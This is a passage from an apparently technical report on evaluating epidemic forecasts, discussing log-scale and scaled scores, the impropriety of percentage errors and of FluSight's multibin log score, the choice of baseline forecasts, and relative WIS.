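Evaluators can reduce the influence of size in several ways. The table applies them to X and Y, listing the error in the large place first. In this example, the large place has 10 million people and its count usually changes by 1,000 cases a week, while the small place has 200,000 people and its count usually changes by 20.

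| Error measure | Method X | Method Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 500 + 50 = 550 | 1,000 + 5 = 1,005 | X |
| Cases per 100,000 people | 5 + 25 = 30 | 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 | Y |
| Error / usual weekly change | 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.0 | 1.0 + 0.25 = 1.25 | Y |
| Square root of cases | 2.5 + 2.2 = 4.7 | 4.9 + 0.2 = 5.1 | X |
| Logarithm of cases | 0.05 + 0.41 = 0.45 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.14 | Y |
| Percentage of the outcome | 5 + 50 = 55 | 10 + 5 = 15 | Y |

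Scoring rates per head corrects for population but not for how common the disease is. If the small place had 2 million people, its 100 cases would be a much lower rate, and X would score better, with 7.5 against 10.25. Rates also don't narrow the gap between peak and quiet weeks, since a place's population hardly changes during an epidemic.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Panja and colleagues used for their 40 datasets, divides each error by the series' usual change in the training data. This gives a small province and a large one similar influence if both series keep varying as they did in the training data. Probabilistic scores can also be scaled. Bracher and colleagues note that two general forecasting competitions, M4 and M5, used scaled interval and quantile scores.

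However, the divisor is the same throughout a series, so the peaks still dominate that series' score. The divisor also depends on what happened in the training period. A province that had a huge wave in training and a quiet test period will have tiny scaled errors and barely affect the overall result, while a province with the opposite history could determine it.

Taking the square root of both forecast and outcome is a milder correction, and X still scores slightly better. The square root makes a perfect forecaster's expected score roughly equal across places if the variance of the counts is proportional to their mean. That holds for a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. But infections are not independent, because one case leads to others, so epidemic counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution implies.

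The logarithm has the same equalising effect if the standard deviation is proportional to the mean. In the equation for the European hub, the square root would be suitable if β were 0.5 and the logarithm if β were 1. The estimates of 0.83 to 0.89 are closer to 1, which supports using the logarithm. Bosse and colleagues checked this by comparing the expected WIS of case forecasts with medians of 10 and 100,000. The scores differed by more than a factor of ten after the square root and by only about a factor of two after the logarithm.

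### What a log-scale score measures

For a point forecast x and an outcome y, the log error is

|log x − log y| = |log(x/y)|,

so only the ratio of forecast to outcome matters. Forecasts of half the outcome and double the outcome both have an error of 0.69. When the forecast is close, the log error is nearly the same as the percentage error, so a miss of 5% gives about 0.05.

To score a probabilistic forecast, the evaluator takes the logarithm of every quantile and of the outcome, then calculates the WIS as usual. The score stays proper because this only redefines the target as log cases. Taking the logarithm of the finished score instead makes it improper, because that softens the penalty for large misses. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues where the true spread was 1, forecasters got the best expected logged CRPS by reporting a spread of 0.9.

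Epidemics grow by multiplication, which gives the log error a second meaning. If a place has y₀ cases now and they grow at an average rate r for t weeks, it will have y₀e^(rt) cases. A forecaster who starts from the same y₀ but expects the rate q will have a log error of

|log(y₀e^(qt)) − log(y₀e^(rt))| = t|q − r|.

This is the error in the weekly growth rate multiplied by the number of weeks.

Absolute error penalises overestimating growth more than underestimating it by the same amount. Suppose a place has 1,000 cases, and a true growth rate of 0.2 a week takes it to 2,226 after four weeks. A forecaster who expects a rate of 0.1 predicts 1,492, which is 734 cases too low. One who expects 0.3 predicts 3,320, which is 1,095 too high. Both have an error of 0.4 on the log scale, but on the natural scale the second error is about 50% larger. A team that is unsure about growth and wants a good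 average WIS on that scale therefore loses less by guessing too low than by guessing equally far too high.

The log scale also puts more weight on missed upswings. If cases rise from 100 to 200 and a method predicts no change, its absolute error is 100 and its log error is 0.69. If it later predicts 12,000 cases just after a peak and 10,000 occur, its absolute error is 2,000 and its log error is 0.18. The error from the overshoot is 20 times as large as the error from the missed upswing on the natural scale, but only about a quarter as large on the log scale.

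This choice does not affect the differences between methods' log scores, because moving from cases to log cases changes every method's log score on a given task by the same amount. However, hubs cannot calculate the log score exactly from quantiles.

### Counts near zero

Zero has no logarithm, so evaluators add a small number a to every forecast and outcome before taking logs. Bosse and colleagues used a = 1. The choice of a makes little difference for counts above about 5a but a large difference for counts below that.

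Suppose a method forecasts two cases and none occur. With an offset of a = 1, its log error is log(3/1) = 1.10, the same as for forecasting 30,000 cases when 10,000 occur. With a = 10 the error falls to 0.18, and with a = 0.001 it rises to 7.6. In the European data, an offset of 0.001 gave the smallest countries the most weight. A very large offset weights places as the natural scale does. Bosse and colleagues suggest plotting each place's average score under several offsets, so that users can see how much each place counts before they choose an offset.

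The log scale also penalises wide forecasts that reach down to zero. A prediction interval from 0 to 5,000 cases and one from 2,500 to 7,500 are equally wide on the natural scale. After adding 1 and taking logs, the first is 8.5 wide and the second 1.1. Arguably, a 50% interval should not include zero in a country with thousands of cases, but the size of the penalty depends on the added 1, which nobody chose for epidemiological reasons.

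### How the log scale changed the European rankings

Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models in the European hub, covering 32 countries from March 2021 to December 2022. For a single forecast task, the models mostly ranked in a similar order on the natural and log scales. Rankings by average score differed much more between the scales, and the difference grew with the horizon. The rankings therefore changed mainly because the log scale shifted weight in the average to different places and weeks, and much less because the models ranked differently on individual tasks.

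The hub's ensemble came first on both scales, for cases and for deaths, which is reassuring for an agency that simply follows the ensemble. For case forecasts, the model ILM-EKF improved most on the log scale because it had often overshot. The hub's baseline scored worse there because it often gave substantial probability to values near zero. Dividing by the baseline's worse score makes every other method look better.

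Seven models are too few to estimate how often a change of scale would alter a ranking elsewhere. Bosse and colleagues also removed about 13% of the observations as anomalies, and under 0.2% of each model's forecasts for being wildly wrong. They did so to show the effect of the log scale clearly, but advise against removing such forecasts in a normal evaluation. A forecast submitted with three extra zeros would greatly inflate a team's average error on the natural scale but add only 6.9 to its log error on that task, so leaving these forecasts in could have made the two rankings differ more.

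### Why evaluators should not divide by the outcome

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages |x − y|/y. It is a relative measure that readers understand easily, but a forecaster can expect to score better on it by reporting a number that is too low.

Suppose outcomes of 50, 100 and 200 are equally likely, so the true median is 100. The table gives the error for each possible report.

| Report | Outcome 50 | Outcome 100 | Outcome 200 | Expected percentage error | Expected log error |
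|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.69 |

The first three error columns show errors as shares of the outcome. Reporting 50 gives the lowest expected percentage error, even though the outcome has a two-in-three chance of being at least 100. On the log scale, it is best to report the true median.

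Dividing by y weights each outcome by 1/y. In the example, the weights 1/50, 1/100 and 1/200 are in the ratio 4:2:1. The forecaster should therefore act as if the three outcomes had probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the median of that distribution is 50.

The distortion grows with uncertainty. If the logarithm of the outcome has a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the forecast with the lowest expected absolute percentage error is e^(−s²) times the median. That is 22% below the median when s is 0.5 and 63% below it when s is 1. MAPE therefore rewards low forecasts most at the longest horizons, where uncertainty is greatest. Bracher and colleagues warn that the measure encourages forecasters to report values that are hard to interpret, rather than their medians or means.

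Dividing the WIS by the outcome, as the IDOBE benchmark by Adiga and colleagues did for its main score, causes the same problem across the whole forecast distribution. In the example, the honest 80% quantile is 200, but a forecaster would expect a better score by reporting 100, which is the 80% quantile under the weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A hospital that used this forecast to prepare for a bad week would prepare for half as many patients as it should.

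This fault would remain even if the doubtful formula in IDOBE is a misprint. Ranking the models by the percentage errors of the medians gives similar results, but this is less reassuring than it seemed, because those errors also favor low forecasts. IDOBE's ranking could still be right if its models are all biased by about the same amount. Rescoring the stored forecasts on the log scale would show whether the ranking holds.

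Evaluators can safely divide forecasts and outcomes by anything fixed before the forecast is due, such as the population, the usual change in the training data or the last observed count. Dividing by the last count turns the forecast into a prediction of the future count as a multiple of the last one. Growth from one future week to the next is harder to score, because separate quantiles for each week don't show how the counts in different weeks are related.

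Dividing by the forecast does not solve the problem. Bosse and colleagues suspected that it could make a score improper but knew of no theoretical argument for this. For point forecasts, the three outcomes above show that it can. If the error is |x − y|/x, a forecast of 100 has an expected error of 0.50 and a forecast of 200 has an expected error of 0.42, so forecasters now have a reason to forecast too high.

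Skill ratios are also technically improper, because they divide by the baseline's score, which depends on the outcomes. Bosse and colleagues describe this as an established practice that most people consider harmless. The risk is small when the divisor is an average over many tasks, because no single outcome changes it much.

### The dispute over FluSight's near misses

FluSight's multibin log score raised a similar problem of scale, because it gave credit for near misses within a fixed distance. The organisers divided influenza-like illness, as a percentage of doctor visits, into bins 0.1 percentage points wide. In 2015–16 the score counted the probability in the correct bin and one bin either side, according to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*. It later counted five bins either side, so probability placed half a percentage point from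 the correct bin earned as much credit as probability in it.

That tolerance accepts a forecast that is 50% too high when the true figure is 1%, but an error of only about 6% when the true figure is 8%. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* notes that large seasons therefore tended to score lower. The paper rescaled the bins for small areas so that their peaks fell in the same bin as the surrounding region's.

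For the timing of a season's start or peak, the tolerance was one week, and there this improper rule can encourage stranger misreporting than overconfidence. In *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, Bracher considers a forecaster who believes there is a one-third chance of a peak in week 4 and a one-sixth chance for each of weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6. This forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 50% for week 3, 50% for week 5 and nothing for week 4, the most likely week. That raises the expected score from −0.64, for reporting their actual beliefs, to −0.46.

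He then tested how much adjusting real forecasts could raise their scores. He took the national forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in 2016–17 and, without using the outcomes, adjusted each one to maximise its expected multibin score, assuming the original forecast was correct. Scores improved for all seven targets. For illness one week ahead, the average score rose from −0.30 to −0.19, which is like raising the typical probability on an acceptable answer from 74% to 83%. The adjusted forecasts were rows of spikes with gaps between them, which no health official could have used.

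Reich and colleagues, who worked with CDC on FluSight, replied in a letter titled *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*. Defenders of the multibin rule valued its practical meaning for officials and its low sensitivity to data revisions. With bins 0.1 points wide, a small later correction to the data can move the outcome into a different bin and change an ordinary log score, even though the forecast is the same.

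These are good reasons to give credit for near misses, but doing so doesn't require an improper score. There is some evidence that teams did not simply tune their models to the official rule. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* describes a system whose builders chose its ensemble weights with the ordinary log score because that score is proper. Still, a contest should not rely on entrants to ignore the score used to rank them.

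*Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* records that FluSight switched to the single-bin log score for the 2019–20 season. FluSight later moved to the WIS. Bracher and colleagues, including Reich, reanalyzed 26 models, and their results suggest that the move to the WIS gave both sides most of what they wanted, because the WIS is proper and agreed very closely with the multibin score on the models' average performance.

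### Which scale suits which question

The choice of scale depends on what the agency wants to learn from the comparison.

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Which method misses the fewest admissions across the country? | WIS on counts |
| Which method best predicts how fast an outbreak will grow or shrink? | WIS on log counts |
| Which method best predicts the burden on local services relative to population? | WIS on rates per head |
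| Which method should a place with no record try first? | WIS on log counts, or scaled by past changes |
| Which method best divides a fixed supply between places? | Allocation score |

For diseases with many weeks at zero, scaling by past changes is safer than the log scale, provided the training period includes some normal variation. For a single hospital, there are no population differences to adjust for, but the choice between counts and logs still affects how much the peak weeks contribute to the score.

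An agency that cares about more than one of these questions can use a weighted sum of the scores, as Bosse and colleagues suggest, and the sum is still proper if each score is proper. The agency has to state a trade-off when it chooses the weights. In the example of X and Y, Y has the better weighted sum of absolute and log errors if the agency considers being wrong by a factor of two, in a place of any size, at least as bad as missing by about 1,000 cases.

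## Which simple forecast to measure against

Method C's lead over A and B depended partly on the choice of baseline. In that invented example, the baseline had a mean weighted interval score (WIS) of 200 in the large state, 40 in the city and 5 in the small country. Suppose the evaluator had instead used a simple forecast that scored the same in the state and the city but 20 in the country. All three methods' ratios in the country would fall to a quarter of their size, shrinking C's advantage there. The average ratios would then be 0.63 for B, 0.64 for A and 0.65 for C, so C would drop from first to last even though the three methods' forecasts were unchanged.

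The COVID-19 and FluSight hubs measure against a forecast that repeats the last value, and so does *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* for Europe. Sherratt and colleagues used one too, but they concede that the right baseline for an epidemic is not obvious. These are the usual candidates:

| Baseline | Forecast | Does well | Does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
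| Last value | The latest count, for every coming week | Short horizons, around a peak | Steady growth or decline |
| Seasonal average | The mean for that week in past years | Long horizons, regular seasons | Early, late or new epidemics |
| Same week last year | Last year's count for that week | Seasons that keep their timing | Any year unlike the last |
| Trend extrapolation | The latest growth, continued | Steady growth or decline | Turning points |
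| Exponential smoothing | A weighted average of past counts | Small, noisy counts | Fast, real changes |
| ARIMA | A pattern fitted to past values and errors | Long records | Short records |

### Repeating the last value

*Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus, gives the formula for the hubs' flat baseline:

Y(t + h) = Y(t) + δ(h).

A simple forecast adds a random change to the latest count at each horizon. The forecaster draws up the distribution of changes by listing every past week-to-week change, then listing each one again with the opposite sign. The median change is therefore zero, so the forecast gives a rise and a fall equal chances even after five weeks of growth. The forecaster cuts off any part of the forecast distribution below zero cases.

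In the Massachusetts forecast at the start of the report, the intervals of 45 to 57, 31 to 71 and 22 to 80 are all centred on 51. This implies that about half of the past weekly changes were six admissions or fewer, and 90% were 29 or fewer.

Many of those past changes come from quiet weeks, when counts barely move, so the intervals are usually too narrow once a wave is under way. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports this for FluSight's national forecasts. In 2024–25, the baseline's 95% intervals contained 71% of outcomes, and its 50% intervals contained 36%. Part of the advantage that methods show over this baseline comes from having wider intervals.

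There are several ways to add spread to a flat forecast. CMU Delphi's *Introducing the flatline forecaster* describes a version that bases its intervals on the same forecast's past errors at the same horizon. Even small changes in method can affect the score. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that in 2021–22 the entry CEID-Walk, also a random walk, had a relative WIS of 0.93, 7% better than the official baseline's.

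### Growth and turning points

A flat forecast predicts no growth, so when counts grow steadily, it underpredicts by more with each week of the horizon. Any method that extrapolates the growth will do much better.

The same method forecasts poorly near a peak. Suppose an outbreak has 100, 200, 400, 800, 800, 400, 200 and 100 cases in eight consecutive weeks. The trend forecast below extends the past week's growth for two more weeks.

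| Forecast made in week | Latest count | Count two weeks later | Flat forecast's error | Trend forecast | Trend forecast's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 800 | 600 | 800 | 0 |
| 3 | 400 | 800 | 400 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 4 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 3,200 | 2,800 |
| 5 | 800 | 200 | 600 | 800 | 600 |
| 6 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2,300 | | 4,200 |

The trend forecast is perfect while cases are rising and while they are falling, but two-thirds of its total error comes from the one forecast made in week 4. The flat forecast benefits near the peak because the rise and the fall cancel out. A flat forecast made in week 3 for week 6 would have been exactly right, because both weeks had 400 cases. To beat the flat forecast near the peak, a method has to predict when growth will stop, which is the hardest part of epidemic forecasting.

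An evaluator who stopped the test in week 4 would see only the first row and conclude that trend extrapolation is unbeatable. Which baseline is harder to beat also depends on the scale. It is the flat forecast on the natural scale but the trend on the log scale, where the errors total 4.2 for the trend and 5.5 for the flat forecast.

Skill against a flat baseline therefore depends on how much the counts moved. These are FluSight's national results from Frutos and colleagues, for the hub's usual ensemble:

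| Season | Ensemble's mean WIS | Flat baseline's mean WIS | Skill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 2,590 | 3,716 | 0.70 |
| 2023–24 | 1,804 | 2,454 | 0.74 |
| 2024–25 | 2,828 | 5,025 | 0.56 |

The ensemble had its best skill ratio in 2024–25, the season with its worst WIS. Admissions had several peaks and changed rapidly that season, so the ensemble's WIS got 57% worse than the year before while the baseline's more than doubled. As a result, the skill ratio improved from 0.74 to 0.56. Influenza forecasting may have improved a little, but most of the change in the ratio could come from the baseline's worse score, so the skill ratios alone could make the improvement look much larger than it was.

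### Seasonal baselines

A seasonal average forecasts the mean of past years for the same time of year, with a spread based on how much those years differed. It is a poor forecast for next week because it ignores the current outbreak, and the latest count is highly informative at that range. It is a much better forecast for three months ahead, by which time the latest count has little predictive value.

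A seasonal average fails when the season is early or late. US influenza activity in 2022 continued into June, and the following season peaked in early December. A seasonal average with a February peak would have been far too low in December and too high in February. Averaging also flattens the peak. If three past seasons each reached 1,000 admissions for one week, but in different weeks, their average never gets much above 333 unless the weeks on either side were also high.

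FluSight could hardly have used a seasonal average when it began forecasting flu admissions. Hospitals did not have to report them until 2 February 2022, so there was no record of normal seasons. The climate baseline that did so badly for COVID-19 admissions had the same weakness, because it was based on less than three years of data for a disease without a regular seasonal pattern.

Using last year's count for the same week avoids the flattening but relies on a single year. Suppose each year's count for a given week varies independently around a common mean with variance s². The error variance is then s²(1 + 1/k) for the average of the past k years and 2s² for last year's count. With five past years, the typical error is 29% larger for last year's count than for the average. Last year's count is the better choice only if the level is drifting, for example because hospitals test more patients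 every year.

Seasonal baselines are strong where the time of year explains most of the variation. *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?*, an evaluation of ecological forecasts, used the average for the day of the year, which its organisers chose after looking at how the variables behaved. West Nile virus is a similar case, because mosquitoes spread it in summer and many US counties have no cases in most years.

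*Better null models for assessing predictive accuracy of disease models* (Keyel and Kilpatrick, 2023) tested ten very simple forecasts of human West Nile cases. Among the strongest were one based on a county's own past cases and one that predicted no cases anywhere. Predicting no cases scores well because, in a county with cases in one year out of ten, it is exactly right in the other nine. That forecast would be useless to an official deciding where to spray for mosquitoes, but a new method that cannot beat it has little predictive skill. Many studies compare their method only with the overall average, which Keyel and Kilpatrick call the lowest bar.

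### Smoothing and ARIMA

A flat forecast treats every wobble in the latest count as real. In a county whose counts vary randomly around a constant mean with variance v, the last value has an error variance of 2v and a long average has one close to v. The flat forecast's typical error is then 41% larger than the average's. Exponential smoothing is a compromise. Each week, the forecaster updates the level by

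new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × old level.

With α = 1, simple exponential smoothing is the flat forecast, and with α near zero it is close to a long average. Versions with extra terms for trend and season are common.

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) predicts the next value from recent values or recent changes and from the model's recent errors. The flat forecast and simple exponential smoothing are both special cases of ARIMA. Auto-ARIMA chooses the number of terms from the data, so an evaluator can run it on thousands of series without tuning by hand.

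ARIMA is a more demanding baseline than a last-value forecast only when it has enough data. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* compared the two on state influenza admissions over two seasons. When fitted to the short official record, ARIMA had at least 21% more error than the last-value forecast. After the researchers extended the record with a method that borrows from related data, ARIMA had 11% to 22% less error. So a new method that beats ARIMA on a data source with a short record might still be less accurate than repeating last week's number.

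With longer records, a plain autoregressive model can be better than the flat forecast. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* used such models for US COVID-19 cases, and they improved on the flat baseline's WIS by about 20% at best and about 10% at the longest horizons. A complicated model with a skill ratio of 0.85 might therefore be no better than a regression on the last few weeks of cases.

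For a slowly changing disease, the choice of simple forecast may hardly matter. *Impact of policy shifts and festival holidays on tuberculosis surveillance* forecast monthly tuberculosis cases in Southwest China for 2024. ARIMA missed by an average of 8.7 cases, a seasonal ARIMA by 9.1, exponential smoothing by 9.4 and a random forest by 9.7. These differences are too small to rank the methods using one year of data from one region.

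### Ten baselines for the same influenza models

For influenza, the choice of baseline greatly affects how many models appear successful. *Mind the Baseline* (Stapper and Funk, 2025) evaluated ten baselines on data from the COVID-19 and influenza hubs. The share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the baseline. In a hub with 30 models, that would mean either three or 28 models beat the baseline with the same forecasts.

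Stapper and Funk's *R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl*, the software that accompanies this work, offers ten types:

- the last value;
- the average of a chosen number of recent counts;
- a smoothed distribution of past counts;
- the average of similar dates in earlier years;
- a straight or curved trend line;
- a rule that classifies the series as rising, falling or stable;
- a decomposition into season, trend and remainder;
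- an autoregressive moving-average model;
- a model for counts whose mean depends on recent counts;
- exponential smoothing.

The user also chooses whether to base the forecast's spread on past forecast errors, simulations of the fitted model or an assumed distribution such as the normal. Two evaluators who report using "exponential smoothing" may therefore have used different baselines.

Stapper and Funk set out criteria for a suitable baseline, and none of the ten baselines met them all. Good calibration and good accuracy did not always occur together. As an extreme example, a baseline that forecasts the distribution of all past counts every week will have well-calibrated intervals in the long run, but they will be as wide in July as in January, so a method can beat it easily. FluSight's flat baseline has the opposite fault. Its median is informative, but its intervals are too narrow.

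The 93% comes from the weakest of the ten baselines, which perhaps nobody would choose for influenza. The 10% is more worrying, because one simple forecast did at least as well as nine in ten of the models.

FluSight's published scores support a milder version of this finding. The table replaces the official baseline with one of the entries, UMass-trends_ensemble, which combined simple time-series baselines. The counts leave out the hub's own ensemble.

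| | Models that beat the flat baseline | Models that beat the ensemble of baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 20 |
| 2022–23 | 11 of 16 | 4 of 15 |

In 2022–23, most teams' models did better than a single simple forecast, but only four did better than a combination of several simple forecasts. The four were MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, CMU-TimeSeries, PSI-DICE and MIGHTE-Nsemble.

### When the baseline changes the order

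In that table, changing the baseline affects how many models look useful but not their ranking. Stapper and Funk found that some baselines also changed the rankings substantially. Whether a baseline can change the ranking depends on how the evaluator combines the scores.

Suppose lower scores are better. Method X scores 10 in one place and 30 in another, and method Y scores 20 in the first and 18 in the second. Of two possible baselines, one scores 10 and 30 in those places, and the other scores 20 and 15.

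| Summary | X, baseline 10 and 30 | Y, baseline 10 and 30 | X, baseline 20 and 15 | Y, baseline 20 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two ratios | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Ratio of mean scores | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Changing the baseline changes which method wins only when we average the ratios. Dividing by the baseline's score in each place weights that place by one over that score. The first baseline does better in the first of the two places, so that place counts three times as much as the second, and X wins because it is better there. The second baseline does better in the second place, so that place counts more and Y wins.

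The ratio of mean scores, which is how this report defines the skill ratio, divides X and Y by the same number. Changing the baseline moves both ratios up or down together. The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two ratios, and it equals

√(score in place 1 × score in place 2) / √(baseline in place 1 × baseline in place 2).

The baseline again appears only in a divisor that X and Y share, so it cannot change which of them ranks higher. The same is true for any number of places, as long as every method forecast the same tasks.

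The ratio of mean scores always puts Y first and the geometric mean always puts X first, so a stable order isn't necessarily the right one. The geometric mean treats halving a score as equally valuable in a large place and a tiny one, and a place where a method scores almost zero can dominate it. The evaluator can justify either choice by what the agency cares about, but can't easily justify a ranking that depends on where the simple forecast, which no one intends to use, happened to do well.

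In the example of A, B and C, the geometric mean ranks C first with either baseline. Counting the places where a method beats the baseline has the same weakness as averaging the ratios, because the choice of baseline can change the ranking. With the baseline of 10 and 30, Y beats it in one place and X in none, while with the baseline of 20 and 15 the reverse is true.

The choice of baseline can also change how methods rank when they forecast different weeks. A team that took part only during steady growth will look much better against a flat forecast than against one that continues the trend. Relative WIS, which the hubs use when teams miss weeks, reduces this problem by comparing methods directly with each other.

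### Prediction markets against an ARIMA model

A simple baseline is most useful when a new kind of forecast already has a good reputation in other fields. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people bet on future events, and the prices imply probabilities. These markets have done well at forecasting elections. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) tests whether they also work for influenza and measles.

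The influenza test covered 16 weekly markets from January to May 2026 on the cumulative rate of hospital admissions in the United States. Dudley and Magdaleno converted FluSight's forecasts into the same ranges that people bet on at Polymarket. Roughly five in six FluSight submissions did better than Polymarket, which ranked at about the 17th percentile, and FluSight's ensemble beat it on every score.

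Dudley and Magdaleno then mixed the market's probabilities with the ensemble's to test whether traders had information that the models lacked. On two scores, the best mixture gave the market no weight. On the third, the continuous ranked probability score, the best weight was 18%, which improved the score only from 1.885 to 1.873. They picked the weights on the same 16 events, so even this small gain is probably overstated.

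Measles had no forecasting hub, so the comparison used an auto-ARIMA model fitted to the cumulative weekly counts. The model beat the prediction market in every month from January to April 2026, with a log score about 34% better on average. It used only past counts, while traders could also use any news.

Traders made some obvious mistakes. In the first influenza market, they put 7.8% of the probability on values below the latest reported cumulative rate, even though a cumulative rate can't fall. This share dropped to about 1% a few weeks later. The markets were also small, with $15,000 to $25,000 in bets in an average week, compared with about $3.7 billion on the 2024 US election.

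Dudley and Magdaleno averaged the market's score over all its prices. They argue that this favours the market, because late prices reflect data that the models did not have. But the average also includes early prices, which may be older than the forecasts they are compared with. A fairer test would use the price when the competing forecast was due. The evidence for the title's claim about simple baselines also covers only measles, over a few months. For influenza, the market was compared with FluSight's models and ensemble, which are much harder to beat than a simple baseline. Even so, agencies have no reason yet to rely on a market that is less accurate than a forecast from past counts every month.

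### One ARIMA model against many

A well-chosen simple comparator can also show which part of a method is doing the work. Felix, Rohani and Drake (2026), in *A single autoregressive integrated moving average with exogenous variable outperforms ensembles*, forecast influenza admissions in 48 states for the seasons from 2022 to 2024. They compared 29 approaches with FluSight's flat baseline and with an ordinary auto-ARIMA model. The approaches differed in three ways:

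- Some models forecast the logarithm of admissions and then converted the result back, so that they were forecasting growth.
- Some had an outside variable from the week before. It could be temperature, the usual admissions for the time of year, admissions in neighbouring states or average admissions across the 48 states.
- Some were ensembles of 27 or 64 models, while others were a single automatically chosen model.

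Taking logarithms helped most. The best outside variable was the average across the states, probably because it shows whether a local rise is part of a national wave. Ensembles typically did not help, and the best performer was a single model that used logarithms and this average across states.

Felix and colleagues have shown that an ensemble of ARIMA models adds little to a good ARIMA model. This is consistent with the strong record of hub ensembles, because they have not shown that one ARIMA model beats an ensemble of many kinds of model. Forecasts with correlated errors add little to each other, just as correlated datasets do. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging 64 models cuts the typical error by only 5%. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) makes the same argument about COVID-19 models, whose errors are highly correlated, and recommends adding models that contribute something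 different.

If Felix and colleagues had used only the flat baseline, any ensemble that beat it would have seemed to show that combining models helps. Including a single auto-ARIMA model let them see that the gain came from something other than combining models. However, the winner was the best of 29 on the same seasons, so some of its lead may be luck. CDC (2026) lists a FluSight entry called UGA_CEID-auto_AVG_LB in its spring forecasts. Judging by its name, this is the winning model, so a better test is already under way.

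Likewise, an agency deciding whether to pay for data needs to know how much the data improve on the best model without them. *Digital Prescription–Based Influenza Activity Forecasting in Jiangxi Province, China* forecast influenza up to two weeks ahead without outside data, with prescription records alone, and with prescription records plus other outside indicators. Comparing the three shows what the data add. Suppose repeating the last value gave an error of 100, the best model without outside data gave 85, and the best model with outside data gave 82. The full system's error would be 18% lower than that of repeating the last value, but the outside data would account for only 3 of those 18 points.

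### One common baseline or the best simple one

*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the EPIFORGE reporting checklist, which 46 modellers and users of forecasts helped to draw up. It recommends that researchers compare their results with a benchmark of their choice where possible, and justify that choice. The benchmark can be a simple model, such as an autoregression or a seasonal average. But if a published model has already improved significantly on simple models for the same kind of target, researchers should compare with that model as far as they can. Pollett and colleagues accept that a new pathogen may have no such benchmark.

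This is good advice, though few of the comparisons in this report would fully meet the part about published models, which is the most demanding. The weakness is that a researcher can justify almost any comparator. With a range from 10% to 93%, choosing the baseline after seeing the scores can improve a model's reported result more than most changes to the model itself. A COVID-19 forecasting study in Germany and Poland, for example, specified one baseline in advance and added two later, though it disclosed this and the additions made the test harder.

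A single flat baseline for every place and disease needs so little data that a hub can use it in the first month of a new outbreak. It is also easy to check and can't be tuned. But it is hard to beat in some settings and very easy to beat in others, so a skill ratio of 0.8 for tuberculosis does not reflect the same level of skill as 0.8 for influenza in December.

The alternative is to use the best simple forecast for each setting. This tests whether a complicated model is worth having, which is the question that matters most to a health department with a limited budget. But picking the best simple forecast after the season brings back the problem of lucky winners. If luck makes the winner look 15% better than it really is, a model that is truly 10% better than all the simple forecasts will appear to lose.

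Using different baselines in different places also makes average ratios harder to interpret, because the weight each place gets varies for reasons unrelated to the forecasting methods.

Evaluators can avoid most of this by using two baselines and fixing both before the test begins. Keyel and Kilpatrick also argue for a combination. One baseline should be the flat forecast, so that results stay comparable across diseases and years. The other should be the simple method that did best in earlier seasons for that disease, such as ARIMA on log counts for influenza admissions or the historical distribution for West Nile virus. If there are no earlier seasons, an average of several simple forecasts is a reasonable substitute, and the record of UMass-trends_ensemble suggests that it would be hard to beat. Evaluators can then rank the methods by mean scores or geometric means, since these rankings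 do not depend on the baseline, and use the two skill ratios only to judge whether the leading methods are good enough to use.

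## How to compare methods that forecast different weeks and places

Ranking methods by their mean scores is fair only if they all perform the same forecasting tasks, which they rarely do in a hub. The US hub for COVID-19 deaths received forecasts from four models in April 2020 and from about 41 a week in 2021. In the European hub, Sherratt and colleagues counted 29 models that ever forecast Germany's cases one week ahead, but only 12 that forecast Liechtenstein's cases or deaths four weeks ahead.

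A team can improve its raw average by skipping the harder forecasts. Cramer and colleagues report that the US baseline had a mean WIS of 35.8 one week ahead and 70.1 four weeks ahead. A team no better than the baseline could therefore have cut its average by roughly a third by submitting only one-week-ahead forecasts instead of all four horizons. Covering easy places also improves the average. Cramer and colleagues excluded territories such as Guam from their averages because they had almost no deaths, which made them easy to forecast.

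### Relative WIS

Suppose a season has equal numbers of easy and hard weeks, and method A forecasts only the easy ones.

| | Easy weeks | Hard weeks | Mean of submitted forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 8 | – | 8 |
| Method B | 6 | 40 | 23 |
| Baseline | 10 | 50 | 30 |

A has much the best mean, although B was more accurate in the weeks that both forecast. Relative WIS corrects this in three steps:

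1. For each pair of methods i and j, divide i's mean score by j's, using only the tasks that both forecast. Call this ratio θ_ij.
2. Take the geometric mean of each method's ratios, θ_i = (θ_i1 × θ_i2 × … × θ_iM)^(1/M), where M is the number of methods.
3. Divide θ_i by the baseline's own geometric mean.

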